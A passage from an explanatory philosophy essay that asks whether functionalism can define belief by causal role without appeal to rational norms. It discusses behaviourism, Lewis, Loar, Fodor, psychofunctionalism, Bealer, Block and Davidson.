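# Can belief be defined by its causal role without appeal to reason?

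## What functionalism says about belief, and the argument against it

Functionalism is the theory in the philosophy of mind that a state is a pain, a desire or a belief because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. Its causal role consists of its typical causes and effects, which include sensory inputs, behaviour and other mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately simple account, on which pain is the state that injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a wish for the state to end, anxiety, and wincing or moaning unless some stronger desire prevents them. On this account, any creature with an internal state that fits the description is in pain, whether the state occurs in neurons or, in a hypothetical android, in silicon.

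In the philosophical sense, to believe something is to regard it as true, with or without strong conviction. Functionalists define a belief by its causes and effects. Suppose Ada believes it will rain and takes an umbrella as she leaves the house. For a functionalist, her state is the belief that it will rain because things like forecasts and dark clouds produce it, and because it leads to things like taking umbrellas. Critics reply that whether it leads her to take the umbrella depends on what else she thinks and wants, and that nobody can list in advance everything else that might matter. They add that which other thoughts matter is settled by what counts as a reason for what, and that what counts as a reason is a question about how people ought to think, which no account of causes can answer.

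### Why behaviourism failed

Functionalism grew out of the failure of logical behaviourism, which held that a statement about someone's mind means the same as a statement about how that person is disposed to behave. Stephen Stich, in *The Theory-Theory* (1983), gives two reasons why philosophers found this attractive. People who know nothing about nervous systems use words like "pain" and "believe" perfectly well, and when they first learned those words, the only signs of mental states their teachers could point to were behaviour. In a well-known example of the approach, from Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), a gardener who expects rain leaves the watering can in the shed, keeps his coat handy and beds out more seedlings. A behaviourist would define Ada's belief that it will rain as a disposition to take an umbrella when she goes out, and to do other things of that sort.

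Peter Geach objected in *Mental Acts* (1957) that nobody can recognise such behaviour as rain-expecting without assuming something about what the agent wants. Ryle's choice of a gardener supplied that assumption, since readers suppose that a gardener wants the garden to do well. Geach's counterexample was Samuel Johnson, who once stood bareheaded in Uttoxeter market-place as a penance. If Johnson had seen a shower coming, he would have expected rain and stayed where he was. Ada, too, takes the umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. The philosopher Ullin Place, who reviewed Ryle's critics in 1999, added that the agent's beliefs about means and ends matter as much as the agent's wants. If Ada thinks that umbrellas are useless against rain, she will leave hers behind however much she dislikes getting wet.

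In *Perceiving* (1957), Roderick Chisholm tried to repair a behavioural definition of expectation and found that each repair brought back a word of the kind the definition was meant to eliminate. He chose expectation because it seemed the mental state most likely to be definable this way. On this definition, to expect an event is to be in a bodily state that the event would "fulfil" or its absence would "disrupt", where fulfilment might be something like reinforcement in a conditioned animal and disruption something like surprise. Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. If he meets her but takes her for someone else, nothing fulfils his state, so the definition has to mention what he perceives or takes to be the case. If he meets her there while believing that he is at the bus terminal, he may be astonished, so it also has to mention his beliefs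 about where he is. If he does not look for her, or has something more pressing on his mind, he may feel neither satisfaction nor surprise, so it has to mention his purposes and other desires too.

The same happens with Ada. She must have noticed the umbrella by the door, believe that it is an umbrella and that it is hers to take, and have no stronger wish to keep her hands free. Stich concluded that behaviourist definitions are plainly false if they leave out other mental states and circular if they include them. Experimental psychologists had a similar problem. Behaviourists who trained rats with food kept the animals well below their normal weight, and so relied on the rats' hunger without including it in their theory.

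Place thought that Ryle's view could survive this objection. The current along a wire depends on both the voltage between its ends and its resistance, so nobody can predict it from either alone, yet resistance is still a disposition. Belief and desire could be paired dispositions of the same kind. The comparison defends the claim that beliefs are dispositions, but it does not show that belief can be defined without other mental terms, which is what the logical behaviourists wanted. A physicist can find a wire's resistance by putting a known voltage across it, whereas any test of what Ada wants assumes something about what she believes. Ohm's law also requires only two quantities, and nobody has said how many Ada's case would need.

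### How functionalists bring the other states in

The functionalist remedy is to define mental states together rather than one at a time. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam proposed that a mind is like an idealised computer that works entirely by following a table of instructions. Each instruction has the form "if the machine is in state S1 and receives input I, it goes into state S2 and produces output O", so what the machine does depends on its present state as well as on the input. On this model, to believe that it will rain is to be disposed to take an umbrella if one looks at the weather report and also wants to stay dry. The behaviourists could not include the condition about wanting to stay dry. Most later functionalists gave up the table, because each of its states is a state of the whole machine at a moment, while Ada holds her belief about the rain alongside many others. They kept the idea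 that the definition of one mental state may mention others.

That need not be circular, though it looks so because the definition of the belief mentions a desire and the definition of the desire will have to mention beliefs. David Lewis explained why with a detective story. A detective tells a group of people that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that X handed Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and that Y set a bomb in the attic. Nobody has heard the names before, but by the end everyone knows what the names mean, because the story relates the three unknowns to one another and to things the listeners already understood, such as attics and lead pipes. The detective could equally have begun "There are three people such that ..." and used no names for them.

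Ada's mental states can be defined in the same way. There are three states such that dark clouds and forecasts tend to cause the first, and all three together tend to cause someone who sees an umbrella by the door to take it. The first is the belief that it will rain, the second the desire to stay dry, and the third the belief that umbrellas keep rain off. If seeing is also defined this way, the full version, which philosophers call a Ramsey sentence, needs no mental words. The circularity is harmless because the definition fixes all the states at once by their places in a single causal pattern.

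This remedy raises a problem, however. A belief forms, and affects thought and action, through other mental states. If a functionalist leaves out a state that helps to turn the belief into action, the definition is wrong. Someone must therefore say which of these mediating states belong in it.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on belief divides the causal role into three parts. Input conditions specify what typically causes people to acquire or revise a belief, output conditions specify the actions that beliefs typically cause, and internal conditions specify how beliefs interact with other states. The entry reports that, on the input side, most theorists take beliefs to respond more or less to evidence. For example, people typically come to believe that it is raining by acquiring evidence that supports this. "Evidence" and "supports" are words for reasons, so a functionalist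 can use them as shorthand only with some account of the causal facts they stand for.

### Being a belief, and being the belief that it will rain

This debate often mixes two questions about Ada's state. The first is what makes it a belief rather than a hope, a desire or an idle supposition. The second is what makes it the belief that it will rain rather than the belief that it will snow. Philosophers call belief, hope and desire propositional attitudes because each relates a thinker to a proposition, something that can be true or false. The proposition is the content of the state. If Ada also hopes that it will rain, she has two attitudes with the same content.

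A common way to distinguish beliefs from desires is by what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes as direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, while the world is supposed to fit a desire. "Supposed to" is again about how things ought to be. A functionalist can try to replace it with a causal difference. For example, a clear sky tends to end Ada's belief that it will rain, but it leaves her desire for rain in place and may lead her to fetch the hose.

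For content, one functionalist proposal is conceptual role semantics. To believe a given proposition, on this view, is to be in a state whose causal relations to other beliefs and desires mirror the inferential, evidential and practical relations of that proposition to others. That it will rain implies that something will fall from the sky, dark clouds are evidence for it, and it makes umbrellas worth carrying. Ada's state has the rain content because it causes and is caused by states that correspond to these. (Putnam and others have argued that content also depends on a thinker's surroundings. That is a separate difficulty, which some functionalists meet by letting the causal role extend into the environment.)

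Mediating states cause different problems for defining the attitude of belief and for defining a belief's content. A definition of the attitude can be general. It might include the principle that someone who wants something, and believes that an action will bring it about, will take that action, all else being equal. This principle applies to every belief, so the definition doesn't have to list particular beliefs or actions. Its weak points are the phrase "all else being equal", which stands in for a list of every state that might interfere, and the need for a general account of which contents are evidence for which. A definition of the content can't be general in this way. Expecting rain differs from expecting snow in the particular thoughts and actions each state connects with, so the definition needs a growing list of those connections. A functionalist might therefore succeed in saying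 what a belief is and still fail to say what makes a belief the belief that it will rain.

### The argument in five steps

The case against functionalism about belief can be put as follows.

1. Anyone who defines belief by its causal role must say which other mental states mediate between the belief and its causes and effects.
2. No finite list of those states is enough, since any belief may bear on any other.
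3. The only general rule for which states bear on which is what counts as a reason for what.
4. That rule is normative, and nobody can restate it in causal terms.
5. So nobody can define belief by its causal role alone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this material as two objections. One concerns holism, the thesis that what makes a state a particular belief depends on its relations to many or all of the thinker's other states. The other concerns the norms of reason. The five steps connect the two objections, because norms come in when the lists prove incomplete. "The boundary problem" is a convenient label for the difficulty of saying which mediating states belong in the definition of belief without using the notion of a good reason. The same term also names an unrelated question about the unity of conscious experience, namely what keeps one person's experience separate from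 another's, which was the subject of a talk at the AAP Conference (2026).

The behaviourists' failure supports premise 1. A definition that omits the wish to stay dry is false of everyone who likes getting wet. The philosophers most inclined to reject the premise think that belief never had so exact a definition. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), compares believing with having a personality trait. To be affable is to match a stereotype, which is a cluster of dispositions. To believe that there is beer in the fridge is also to match a stereotype, which includes being ready to say so, to look there if one wants a beer, and to offer a beer to a thirsty guest. An affable person can occasionally be curt, and Ada can expect rain while lacking some of the dispositions that usually go with expecting it. The theorist therefore doesn't need a complete list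 of dispositions. But the account still refers to other mental states, since one of the dispositions is to look in the fridge *if one wants a beer*, and a critic may still ask why a given disposition belongs in the stereotype.

In support of premise 2, suppose that Ada usually takes a bus from her door to the door of her office. She may then expect rain, want to stay dry, believe that an umbrella would keep her dry, and still leave hers at home. If she believes that the bus drivers are on strike, she will take it, and whether she believes that may depend on how far she trusts the newspaper that reported the strike. Her belief about the strike thus mediates between her expecting rain and her taking the umbrella, but nobody listing the mediating states for weather beliefs would have thought to include it. The list must also cover what Ada does *not* believe, for instance that the umbrella is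 broken.

A functionalist could avoid selecting among Ada's states by including all of them in the definition, since she has only so many at any moment. But then her brother, who disagrees with her about politics and reasons a little differently, could not share her belief that it will rain. Lewis and Sydney Shoemaker, another functionalist, proposed less drastic answers. On the first, a creature has our beliefs if its states approximately play the roles in our theory. On the second, its states need only play the roles in a smaller part of the theory that defines those beliefs. The first proposal loosens the demand in premise 1, so that an incomplete list may be enough, while the second contradicts premise 2 outright. The first still needs a standard for how close the approximation must be, and the second needs to specify which part of the theory is the defining one. According to the encyclopedia's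 entry, these are not easy questions.

Ada's belief about the strike bears on whether she takes an umbrella, but her belief that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal does not. The natural explanation is that the strike gives her a reason to expect a walk, while Lisbon's being the capital gives her no reason for anything to do with rain. Reasons also appear to exclude some causal connections. If the thought of rain always sets Ada humming a particular song, her belief causes the humming, but the humming plays no part in making that belief the belief that it will rain. These two points make the case for premise 3.

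A functionalist can exclude the song more simply, by saying that only *typical* effects count and that Ada's humming is peculiar to her. The two rules give different results for mistakes that nearly everyone makes. After a long run of dry days, many people may feel that rain is due, as a gambler feels that red is due after a run of black. This connection would be typical, even though the dry days would be no reason to expect rain. Stich and Janet Levin have argued that such connections belong in the account. On their view, people ascribe beliefs to others by asking whether they use principles of inference and action sufficiently like their own, whether those principles are rational or familiar fallacies. This denies premise 3, because the general rule becomes resemblance to us, which is a matter of fact, but it also makes belief depend on who "we" are.

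Premise 4 contains two claims, and the first is much easier to defend. A norm, unlike a causal generalisation, still holds when someone fails to conform to it. If Ada hears the forecast, sees the black sky and does not expect rain, she is a counterexample to any law that people in her position always expect it. The norm that they ought to expect it is unaffected, and Ada has made a mistake. Critics of functionalism infer that explaining her action by her beliefs and desires means showing that it makes sense by the standards of good reasoning, and that such an explanation must be judged by different evidence from a causal one.

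Most functionalists dispute the second claim, that nobody can restate the rule in causal terms. Some say that the supposed norms are really idealised descriptions. Boyle's law describes how a gas behaves under ideal conditions without prescribing anything, and on this view principles about belief describe what normal people would think and do under ideal conditions in the same way. The comparison works only if those conditions can be described in physical terms. "Awake, sober and not distracted" might pass, but if the description must also include "thinking clearly", it relies on a norm again. Jerry Fodor and Georges Rey accepted that people consult norms when they ascribe beliefs, but denied that this rules out a causal account. They argued that causal relations among a person's states may roughly mirror the norms, and that observers can find out whether they do. Brian Loar and others suggested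 that the norms a believer must satisfy may amount to little more than not holding obviously contradictory beliefs and not acting against one's strongest avowed desires. So few norms would be much easier to match with a causal description. The critics' claim is most secure if the norms of reason are uncodifiable, meaning that no finite set of principles states them in full.

The conclusion concerns only how belief is defined, so someone could accept all five steps and still say that Ada's belief caused her to take the umbrella. Donald Davidson and John McDowell are the main defenders of the view behind premises 3 and 4, that having beliefs involves being subject to what Davidson called the constitutive ideal of rationality. Normative functionalists also accept the conclusion, but they still define a belief by its role. For them, the role consists in what a person who has the belief ought,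 or is entitled, to infer and do. On this view, Ada's state is the belief that it will rain partly because, given that she wants to stay dry, she ought to take the umbrella, which is true even on a morning when she forgets it.

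## The functionalist case: common sense or psychology supplies the role

Analytic functionalists take the causal role of belief from common sense, meaning what everybody already knows about how beliefs arise and what they lead to. Psychofunctionalists take it from experimental psychology. Both can decide which mediating states belong in the definition without using the notion of a good reason. A mediating state belongs if common knowledge connects it with belief, or if psychologists find a connection, and both are matters of fact.

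### Lewis's method on a four-line theory

David Lewis developed the technique that most functionalists now use. *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis 1972) treats common-sense psychology as though it were a scientific theory that had introduced "belief" and "desire" as technical terms. Lewis thought these words mean what they would mean if someone had invented such a theory, though he didn't think anyone had. The theory consists of platitudes about the causes and effects of mental states. Lewis included only platitudes that everyone knows, and that everyone knows everyone else knows, because he thought the meanings of words are common knowledge, so the platitudes that give them meaning must be too.

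A miniature theory for Ada might have four lines.

1. Dark clouds overhead, and forecasts of rain on the radio, tend to cause the belief that it will rain.
2. A recent soaking tends to cause the desire to stay dry.
3. Standing under umbrellas in the rain tends to cause the belief that umbrellas keep rain off.
4. When someone with the belief that it will rain, the desire to stay dry and the belief that umbrellas keep rain off passes an umbrella on her way out, these states tend together to cause her to pick it up.

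To turn this into a definition, join the four lines with "and" so that they make one long sentence. Then replace "the belief that it will rain" with *x* wherever it occurs, "the desire to stay dry" with *y*, and "the belief that umbrellas keep rain off" with *z*. The result, *T(x, y, z)* for short, contains words for clouds, radios, umbrellas and causing, but none for mental states. Putting "there are states *x*, *y* and *z* such that" in front gives the Ramsey sentence, ∃x∃y∃z *T(x, y, z)*, which is true if some three states are causally related in this way. Lewis added that only one trio of states may be so related. The definition then reads as follows:

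*S* believes that it will rain if and only if exactly one trio of states *x*, *y*, *z* satisfies *T(x, y, z)*, and *S* is in *x*.

Changing the last words to "*S* is in *y*" gives the definition of wanting to stay dry.

Line 1 mentions forecasts as well as clouds to exclude the state of Ada's eyes when light from the clouds reaches them. If the line mentioned only clouds, that state would fit the place of *x* about as well as her belief does, since clouds cause it and it contributes to her picking up the umbrella. A voice on the radio doesn't put her eyes in that state. But four lines are too few to exclude every rival. For example, the belief that it will pour has much the same causes and effects as the belief that it will rain. Lewis held in 1972 that if two trios satisfied a theory equally well, its terms would probably name nothing, so a usable theory has to be much longer than this one.

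Defining the three states together is no more circular than introducing the detective's three conspirators together. Similarly, you can't find *x* from *x* + *y* = 10 or *x* − *y* = 4 alone, because each equation also contains *y*, but you can solve them together to get *x* = 7 and *y* = 3.

A psychological theory, like a set of equations, can also have no solution. Lewis accepted that if nothing in people came near to fitting the platitudes, there would be no beliefs. To keep one false platitude from having this result, he replaced the conjunction of all the platitudes with a cluster, which requires only that most of them hold (three of Ada's four, say). He also let the terms name states that come close enough to fitting.

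The definition leaves open what beliefs are made of. Lewis argued that if the belief that it will rain is defined as whatever state occupies a certain causal role, and physiologists discover that a certain neural state occupies that role, then the belief is that neural state. Other functionalists identify the belief with the more abstract property of having some state in that role. The label "functionalist" is so contested that Lewis wrote in *Reduction of Mind* that he did not know whether it applied to him. The disagreement over what beliefs are does not affect the argument about reason, since both sides define belief by its causal role.

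### From particular beliefs to belief in general

A theory that named every belief separately would never end, since there are as many beliefs as there are propositions to believe. Lewis answered this objection in a footnote by suggesting that belief is a single state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers. The platitudes can then be general, with variables for the propositions. One is that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. Another might be that, for any *p* and *q*, someone who believes *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, tends to believe *q*.

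The functionalist replaces "believes" and "wants" with variables for relations. *S* then believes *p* if and only if *S* stands to *p* in the relation that occupies the place of "believes".

This is the best functionalist answer to the bus strike case. No platitude is about strikes, but if Ada believes that the drivers are on strike, and that if they are on strike she will have to walk, the general principle about "if" predicts that she will come to believe that she will have to walk. A few such principles cover any number of mediating states, including ones nobody has thought of. However, both principles describe how a sensible person thinks. Logically, *q* follows from *p* and "if *p* then *q*", and taking the means to one's ends is the simplest rule of practical reason. The functionalist has therefore avoided an endless list by relying on principles that look very much like norms.

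### Platitudes about reason

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis imagined someone who knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including his history and what would happen to him in other circumstances, and who wants to work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis was asking how the physical facts settle these things, not how an investigator could discover them. He answered that Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings are whichever ones best fit the physical facts together with six principles of our common-sense theory of persons. Four of the principles concern language, such as the principle that Karl's sincere utterances should normally express things he believes, and the other two concern reason.

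The Principle of Charity is that an interpreter should represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and wanting what he ought to want. Lewis explained "ought to believe" as what we believe, or would have believed in Karl's place. He then refined the principle to allow for differences in evidence, requiring that some common inductive method (a way of getting from evidence to beliefs) would produce roughly our beliefs from our evidence and roughly Karl's from his.

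The Rationalization Principle is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hoped to state this with decision theory, the mathematical theory of choice. What Karl does at a given moment should have the highest expected utility of the things he could do then. An action's expected utility is the average value to him of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable he thinks they are.

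Some invented numbers for Ada show how the two principles work together. Suppose she values being dry with her hands free at 10, being dry with an umbrella to carry at 8, and getting wet at 0. If she thinks the probability of rain is 0.7, leaving the umbrella behind has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 = 3 and taking it has an expected utility of 8, so taking it fits these beliefs and desires. It wouldn't fit if she thought the probability was 0.1, because leaving the umbrella would then have an expected utility of 9. But an interpreter could keep the 0.1 by supposing that Ada hardly minds carrying umbrellas and values being dry with one at 9.5. Both interpretations fit what she does, but charity favors the first, because she has seen a black sky and we would expect rain if we had seen it.

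Lewis thus accepts a rationality constraint. He thought that any system of beliefs and desires must more or less conform to the principles, so a creature whose states formed no roughly rational pattern would have no beliefs. This grants the critics much of what they want from premise 3, that reason determines which states bear on which, but not premise 4, that the rule is normative and nobody can restate it in causal terms. Lewis spells out the two principles without normative words. He replaces "what he ought to believe" with what a shared method would produce from Karl's evidence, and "good reasons" with the highest of several numbers. People ought to add correctly, but whether a calculator displays 12 when someone enters 7 + 5 is a fact about its circuits. Likewise, the standards of reason could describe a pattern, and whether Karl's states fit it could be an ordinary fact about him.

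Lewis also replied to the claim that explaining an action by someone's reasons is unlike explaining it causally. The explanation "Ada took the umbrella because she expected rain and wanted to stay dry" includes no causal law. But on his definition, someone can have beliefs and desires only if their states are related to behaviour by the laws in the platitudes, so saying that Ada expected rain already implies the laws that a causal explanation needs.

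The normative words may not drop out as completely as this suggests, because the refined principle relies on the notion of a common inductive method. Karl's evidence is different from ours, so an interpreter could always devise a rule such as "given our evidence, believe what we believe; given Karl's evidence, believe that the moon is made of cheese". If that counts as an inductive method, the principle excludes almost nothing. The obvious ground for not counting it is that it is unreasonable, but Lewis later offered a different one. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) he argued that some properties are objectively more natural than others, as being green is more natural than being green until a certain date and blue afterwards, and that correct interpretations favour the more natural ones. This replaces a standard of good reasoning with a claim about the world, but a critic can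 ask why the two should agree.

The list of principles is also open, since Lewis allowed that he might have overlooked important ones. If someone proved that two quite different interpretations of Karl fitted all the principles perfectly, he would conclude that a principle was still missing. His test for admitting a new principle was whether it belongs to common sense, and he defended decision theory as common sense in an unfamiliar notation. But the common-sense versions are about what people ought to believe or have good reasons to believe, and the theorist replaces these words with a formula. That is enough for Lewis if formulas can capture the norms completely, but if the norms can't be codified, his formulas only approximate the standard by which people actually judge what Karl believes.

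There may be another way to remove the normative words. Bealer (1997) argues against functionalism overall in *Self-Consciousness*, but points out that if common-sense psychology contains a normative term such as "psychologically normal", a functionalist can replace it with a variable like any other psychological term. One could try the same with "is a good reason for". The definition would then require only that there be *some* relation between propositions such that people tend to believe whatever stands in that relation to what they already believe. Almost any creature would meet this condition, however erratic its thinking, because its habits of thought would themselves supply a relation. The proposal therefore helps only if other platitudes describe the relation in causal terms fully enough to single out the right one.

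### Loar's smaller set of norms

A functionalist could also try to rely less on reason from the start. In *Mind and Meaning* (1981), Loar wanted to explain what words mean by the mental states of those who use them, so he couldn't use the meanings of words to say which states those are. He therefore treated propositions as an index, much as we use numbers for temperature. The number 20 marks a room's place on a scale without being anything inside the room, and relations between numbers correspond to physical relations between rooms. Similarly, a proposition picks out an internal state by that state's place in a system of states. If *f* is a function that assigns a state to each proposition, then to believe *p* is to be in the state *f(p)*, provided that *f* is the function that satisfies the theory.

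Loar placed only weak conditions of rationality on the function *f*, such as not holding obviously contradictory beliefs. Under this condition, nobody is in *f(p)* and *f(not-p)* at the same time when the contradiction is obvious. Loar could treat this as a causal condition because *f(p)* and *f(not-p)* are physical states, and whether being in one prevents a person from being in the other is a physical fact. The contradiction is between the propositions that index these states. Similarly, heat flows from the body with the higher number to the body with the lower one, but this doesn't imply that the bodies follow rules of arithmetic.

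Conditions this weak are easy to restate in causal terms, but they do little to determine what a person believes. Suppose we swapped "rain" and "snow" in every proposition in the index, so that the state once assigned to "it will rain" was now assigned to "it will snow", and vice versa. Contradictory propositions would still be contradictory, so the new index would meet the condition as well as the old one. A functionalist must therefore also relate some of the states to their causes in perception, so that falling rain tends to produce the one indexed by "it is raining". This works well for rain, but beliefs about inflation or the age of the universe are much further from perception and are connected to it mostly by evidence and inference. To tell these beliefs apart, a functionalist needs further conditions on what people infer from what, and those are the norms that are hardest to restate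 in causal terms.

### Fodor's division of labour

Jerry Fodor thought that functionalists tried to explain too much about belief by its causal role. In *A Reply to Brian Loar's "Must Beliefs Be Sentences?"* (1982), he argued that the only version of functionalism likely to succeed with belief and desire is one that treats them as relations to mental representations, which he took to be sentences in an inner "language of thought". On this view, to believe that it will rain is to stand in a certain computational relation to an inner sentence meaning that it will rain. Philosophers often picture this as having the sentence in one's "belief box", and wanting rain as having the same sentence in one's "desire box".

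The causal role only has to define the belief box. It consists of general facts about how sentences get into the box, what happens to them there and how they combine with sentences in the desire box to produce action. For example, if the belief box contains "if *P* then *Q*" and also *P*, the mind tends to add *Q*. This process depends only on the shapes of the sentences, as a computer's operations do, so the box can be described without mentioning rain, umbrellas or strikes.

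A separate theory explains what the sentences mean. Fodor's version was, roughly, that an inner symbol means *horse* if horses cause it, and if anything else that causes it, such as a cow on a dark night, does so only because horses do. Since meaning on this theory doesn't depend on inference, Ada and her brother can share the belief that it will rain however much they disagree about politics, as long as each has a sentence with that meaning in the belief box.

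This division would remove the need for a growing list of connections for each belief, which is the harder part of the boundary problem. Wolfgang Schwarz objects that role and content belong together. A state might work in every respect like a desire for coffee, sending its owner to the kitchen and going away after a cup. If role and content were independent, causal relations to the environment could give this state the content that horses can fly. Schwarz argues that it would still not be a desire that horses can fly, because it has the wrong effects, and that it would not be a belief that they can for the same reason. He concludes that theories like Fodor's do not explain why states with a given content behave as they typically do.

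Fodor's defenders can reply that learning and evolution keep content and behaviour in line, since an animal whose coffee symbol made it look for horses would not do well. This may explain why there are no such animals, but not what such an animal would be thinking. Anyone who says it would have no thoughts at all is making a sensible match between content and behaviour part of having beliefs, which Lewis's Rationalization Principle also requires.

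### Taking the role from experiments

Fodor was also one of the founders of psychofunctionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the approach with his example of a psychologist who explains forgetting by the decay of "memory traces". Trace decay is whatever brain process has the causes and effects described in the theory, and the psychologist doesn't need to ask what ordinary people mean by "forget". A psychofunctionalist can recognise distinctions that common sense misses, and can drop common-sense states for which psychologists find no evidence.

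Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum apply this approach to belief in "Against Dispositionalism" (2018), a reply to Schwitzgebel's view that believing resembles having a personality trait. They agree with Fodor that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and they argue that psychological generalisations about how people acquire, store and change beliefs define the relation. Some of these generalisations would surprise someone who expects people to be rational. For example, they hold that people automatically accept a claim as they understand it, and reject it only afterwards and with effort. This hypothesis draws heavily on experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, in which people interrupted while learning that a statement was false tended to remember it later as true. Other psychologists dispute how general the effect is. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also hold that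 people store beliefs in separate fragments, so that someone can hold two contradictory beliefs without noticing, and that evidence against a belief people care about can be so uncomfortable that they look for ways to keep it.

If this is right, premise 3 is false as a claim about human belief. On this view, belief is defined partly by a causal regularity that no norm of reason recommends, namely that people accept whatever they understand. The psychologist doesn't choose which generalisations to include by asking what rationally supports what. The psychofunctionalist also doesn't need to restate norms in causal terms, because the generalisations are already causal.

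But a psychologist studying how people acquire beliefs must already be able to recognise a belief. Gilbert took a participant's later judgement that a statement was true as a sign of belief, and he relied on common sense rather than psychology to do so. Loar and Stich worried that if psychology departed too far from common sense, a theory built on it would no longer be about beliefs. Terence Horgan and James Woodward replied that future psychology would probably stay recognisably close to common sense. If it does, psychofunctionalists can use common sense to identify beliefs and experiments to discover their causal role. They then have to show that identifying beliefs by common sense does not depend on what it would be reasonable for a participant to think.

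### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Bealer's main objection concerns people who think about their own minds, and has nothing to do with reason. His example is pain, but belief raises the same difficulty. Suppose it is a platitude that someone who reflects on what she believes comes to believe that she believes it. Ada believes that it will rain, so on reflection she believes that she believes that it will rain. The word "believes" occurs both inside and outside the description of what she believes.

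Lewis's method replaces the word with the same variable in both places. For many functionalists, that variable stands for the physical relation that plays the role of belief in Ada. If that is some neural relation *N*, the definition implies that when Ada reflects, she comes to believe that she stands in *N* to the proposition that it will rain. This is the wrong content, because she may never have heard of neurons. Bealer therefore objects that these definitions attribute to people the wrong beliefs about their beliefs. He doesn't accuse these definitions of circularity, but he does make that charge against functionalists who follow Fodor. They have to explain what makes an inner symbol mean *thinks*, and Bealer argues that if they appeal to the symbol's causal or inferential role, their explanation is viciously circular.

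McCullagh (2000), in *Functionalism and Self-Consciousness*, accepted that the standard method gives the wrong result and set out to repair it. The natural repair leads to an infinite regress. The repair is to say that Ada believes she is in some state or other that plays the role of believing that it will rain, which would be true of her whatever her brain is made of. But specifying that role requires stating the whole psychological theory, including the platitude about reflection. The theory would then have to contain a complete statement of itself, which would contain another, and so on.

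McCullagh's solution was to use a smaller theory inside the platitude, made by removing from the full theory every line in which one mental word occurs inside the content of another. The smaller theory would describe a creature that believes things about the weather and wants to stay dry but never thinks about its own mind. The role of belief in that creature can be stated without a regress, and Ada can think of her own belief as a state with that role. She can do this without knowing everything about the role, just as she can think about her brother without knowing everything about him. McCullagh added that no physical thinker could specify the complete role of one of her own thoughts, because specifying it would become part of the role, and she would have to specify that too.

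The answer removes the regress, but it implies that when ordinary people think about their beliefs, they think of them as physical states with a causal role. Many people would deny this. McCullagh fell back on the claim that even if this isn't exactly what they think, it is true in the same circumstances as what they think, provided functionalism is correct. The answer also assumes that an unreflective creature could have beliefs much like ours. Many philosophers would accept this, but Davidson held that nobody can have beliefs without the concept of belief. Bealer's objection therefore gives functionalists a reason to revise Lewis's method, but it doesn't by itself show that belief can't be defined by its causal role.

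### Too many minds or too few

Ned Block objected in "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978) that a functional definition will be either too liberal, counting things without minds as having them, or too chauvinistic, excluding things that have minds but differ from us. He imagined someone rich enough to take control of Bolivia's economy and manipulate it until its credits, debits and balances were causally related in the way a person's mental states are. If the definition requires only "some inputs" and "some outputs", with the right pattern between them, the economy meets it. Requiring light on the eyes and movements of the hands would exclude the economy, but also an intelligent creature without eyes or hands.

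Analytic functionalists are more exposed to the charge of liberalism, because platitudes are few and vague. Their defenders reply that common sense includes more than people can readily state. Careful questioning can bring out similarities and differences among mental states that people know but have never put into words, and each of these makes the definition stricter. The charge is also less damaging for belief than for pain. Hardly anyone will accept that an economy could feel pain. But to meet the general platitudes about belief, an economy would need a state for every proposition a person can believe, and these states would have to combine with its goals to produce suitable actions in any circumstances. It is less obvious that such a system would have no beliefs.

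Psychofunctionalists have the opposite problem, since the more human psychology they build into the definition, the fewer creatures will fit it. Some are willing to say that only creatures psychologically like us share our mental states, but that is hard to accept for belief. Visitors from another planet might weigh every claim before accepting it and notice at once when two of their beliefs conflict. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's generalisations would be false of them, yet they seem to believe things at least as clearly as we do. A psychofunctionalist could keep only more abstract generalisations, such as that beliefs respond to evidence and guide action. But they would then need some basis other than resemblance to human beings for choosing which generalisations to keep, because the visitors differ from us precisely in reasoning better. Rationalists can explain that we would still count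 the visitors as believers because they treat evidence and contradictions as a believer ought to.

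## The case that rational norms define belief: Davidson and McDowell

On the rationalist view, the visitors have beliefs because their thinking meets the standards of reason, however little it otherwise resembles human thinking. The best-known argument for this view began with Davidson's *Mental Events* (1970), where he tried to reconcile the claim that thoughts have effects in the physical world with the claim that no strict laws cover thoughts. In 1985, John McDowell used the second claim to argue against functionalism, and against Loar's theory in particular.

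### Davidson's argument in "Mental Events"

For Davidson, a strict law is as precise and free of exceptions as a law can be, and needs no escape clause such as "all else being equal". He accepted rough generalisations about the mind. For example, people who see black clouds usually expect rain, which is a good reason to think that the next person who sees them will expect it too. But he denied that anyone could sharpen such a generalisation into a strict law linking beliefs with physical events. His argument has four steps.

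1. Nobody can attribute a belief to a person on its own, but only as part of a larger set of beliefs, desires and other attitudes.
2. Anyone who attributes such a set must try to make it consistent and sensible, and must be ready to revise it as more evidence comes in.
3. Physical descriptions answer to different evidence, and nobody has to revise them to make a person come out reasonable.
4. So no strict law links beliefs with physical states.

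Davidson supported the first step by pointing to the failure of behaviourist definitions like the one Chisholm tried to repair. He thought the repairs would never end, because beliefs and desires lead to behaviour only as other attitudes modify them, "without limit". But he called this failure only a hint of what was wrong, and noted that physical quantities are interdependent too.

For the second step, Davidson compared belief with length. If one rod is longer than another, which is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third. Suppose someone compares three rods in pairs and seems to find that *a* is longer than *b*, *b* is longer than *c*, and *c* is longer than *a*. She could conclude that the principle is false, but then she couldn't assign lengths to the rods, since no three numbers can be related in this way. She would do better to suspect that her test is faulty or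 that the rods are bending. Davidson concluded that such principles partly determine what it is to have a length. In his view, consistency and good sense do the same for belief. If Ada seems to believe both that it will rain and that nothing will fall from the sky, we have probably misunderstood her.

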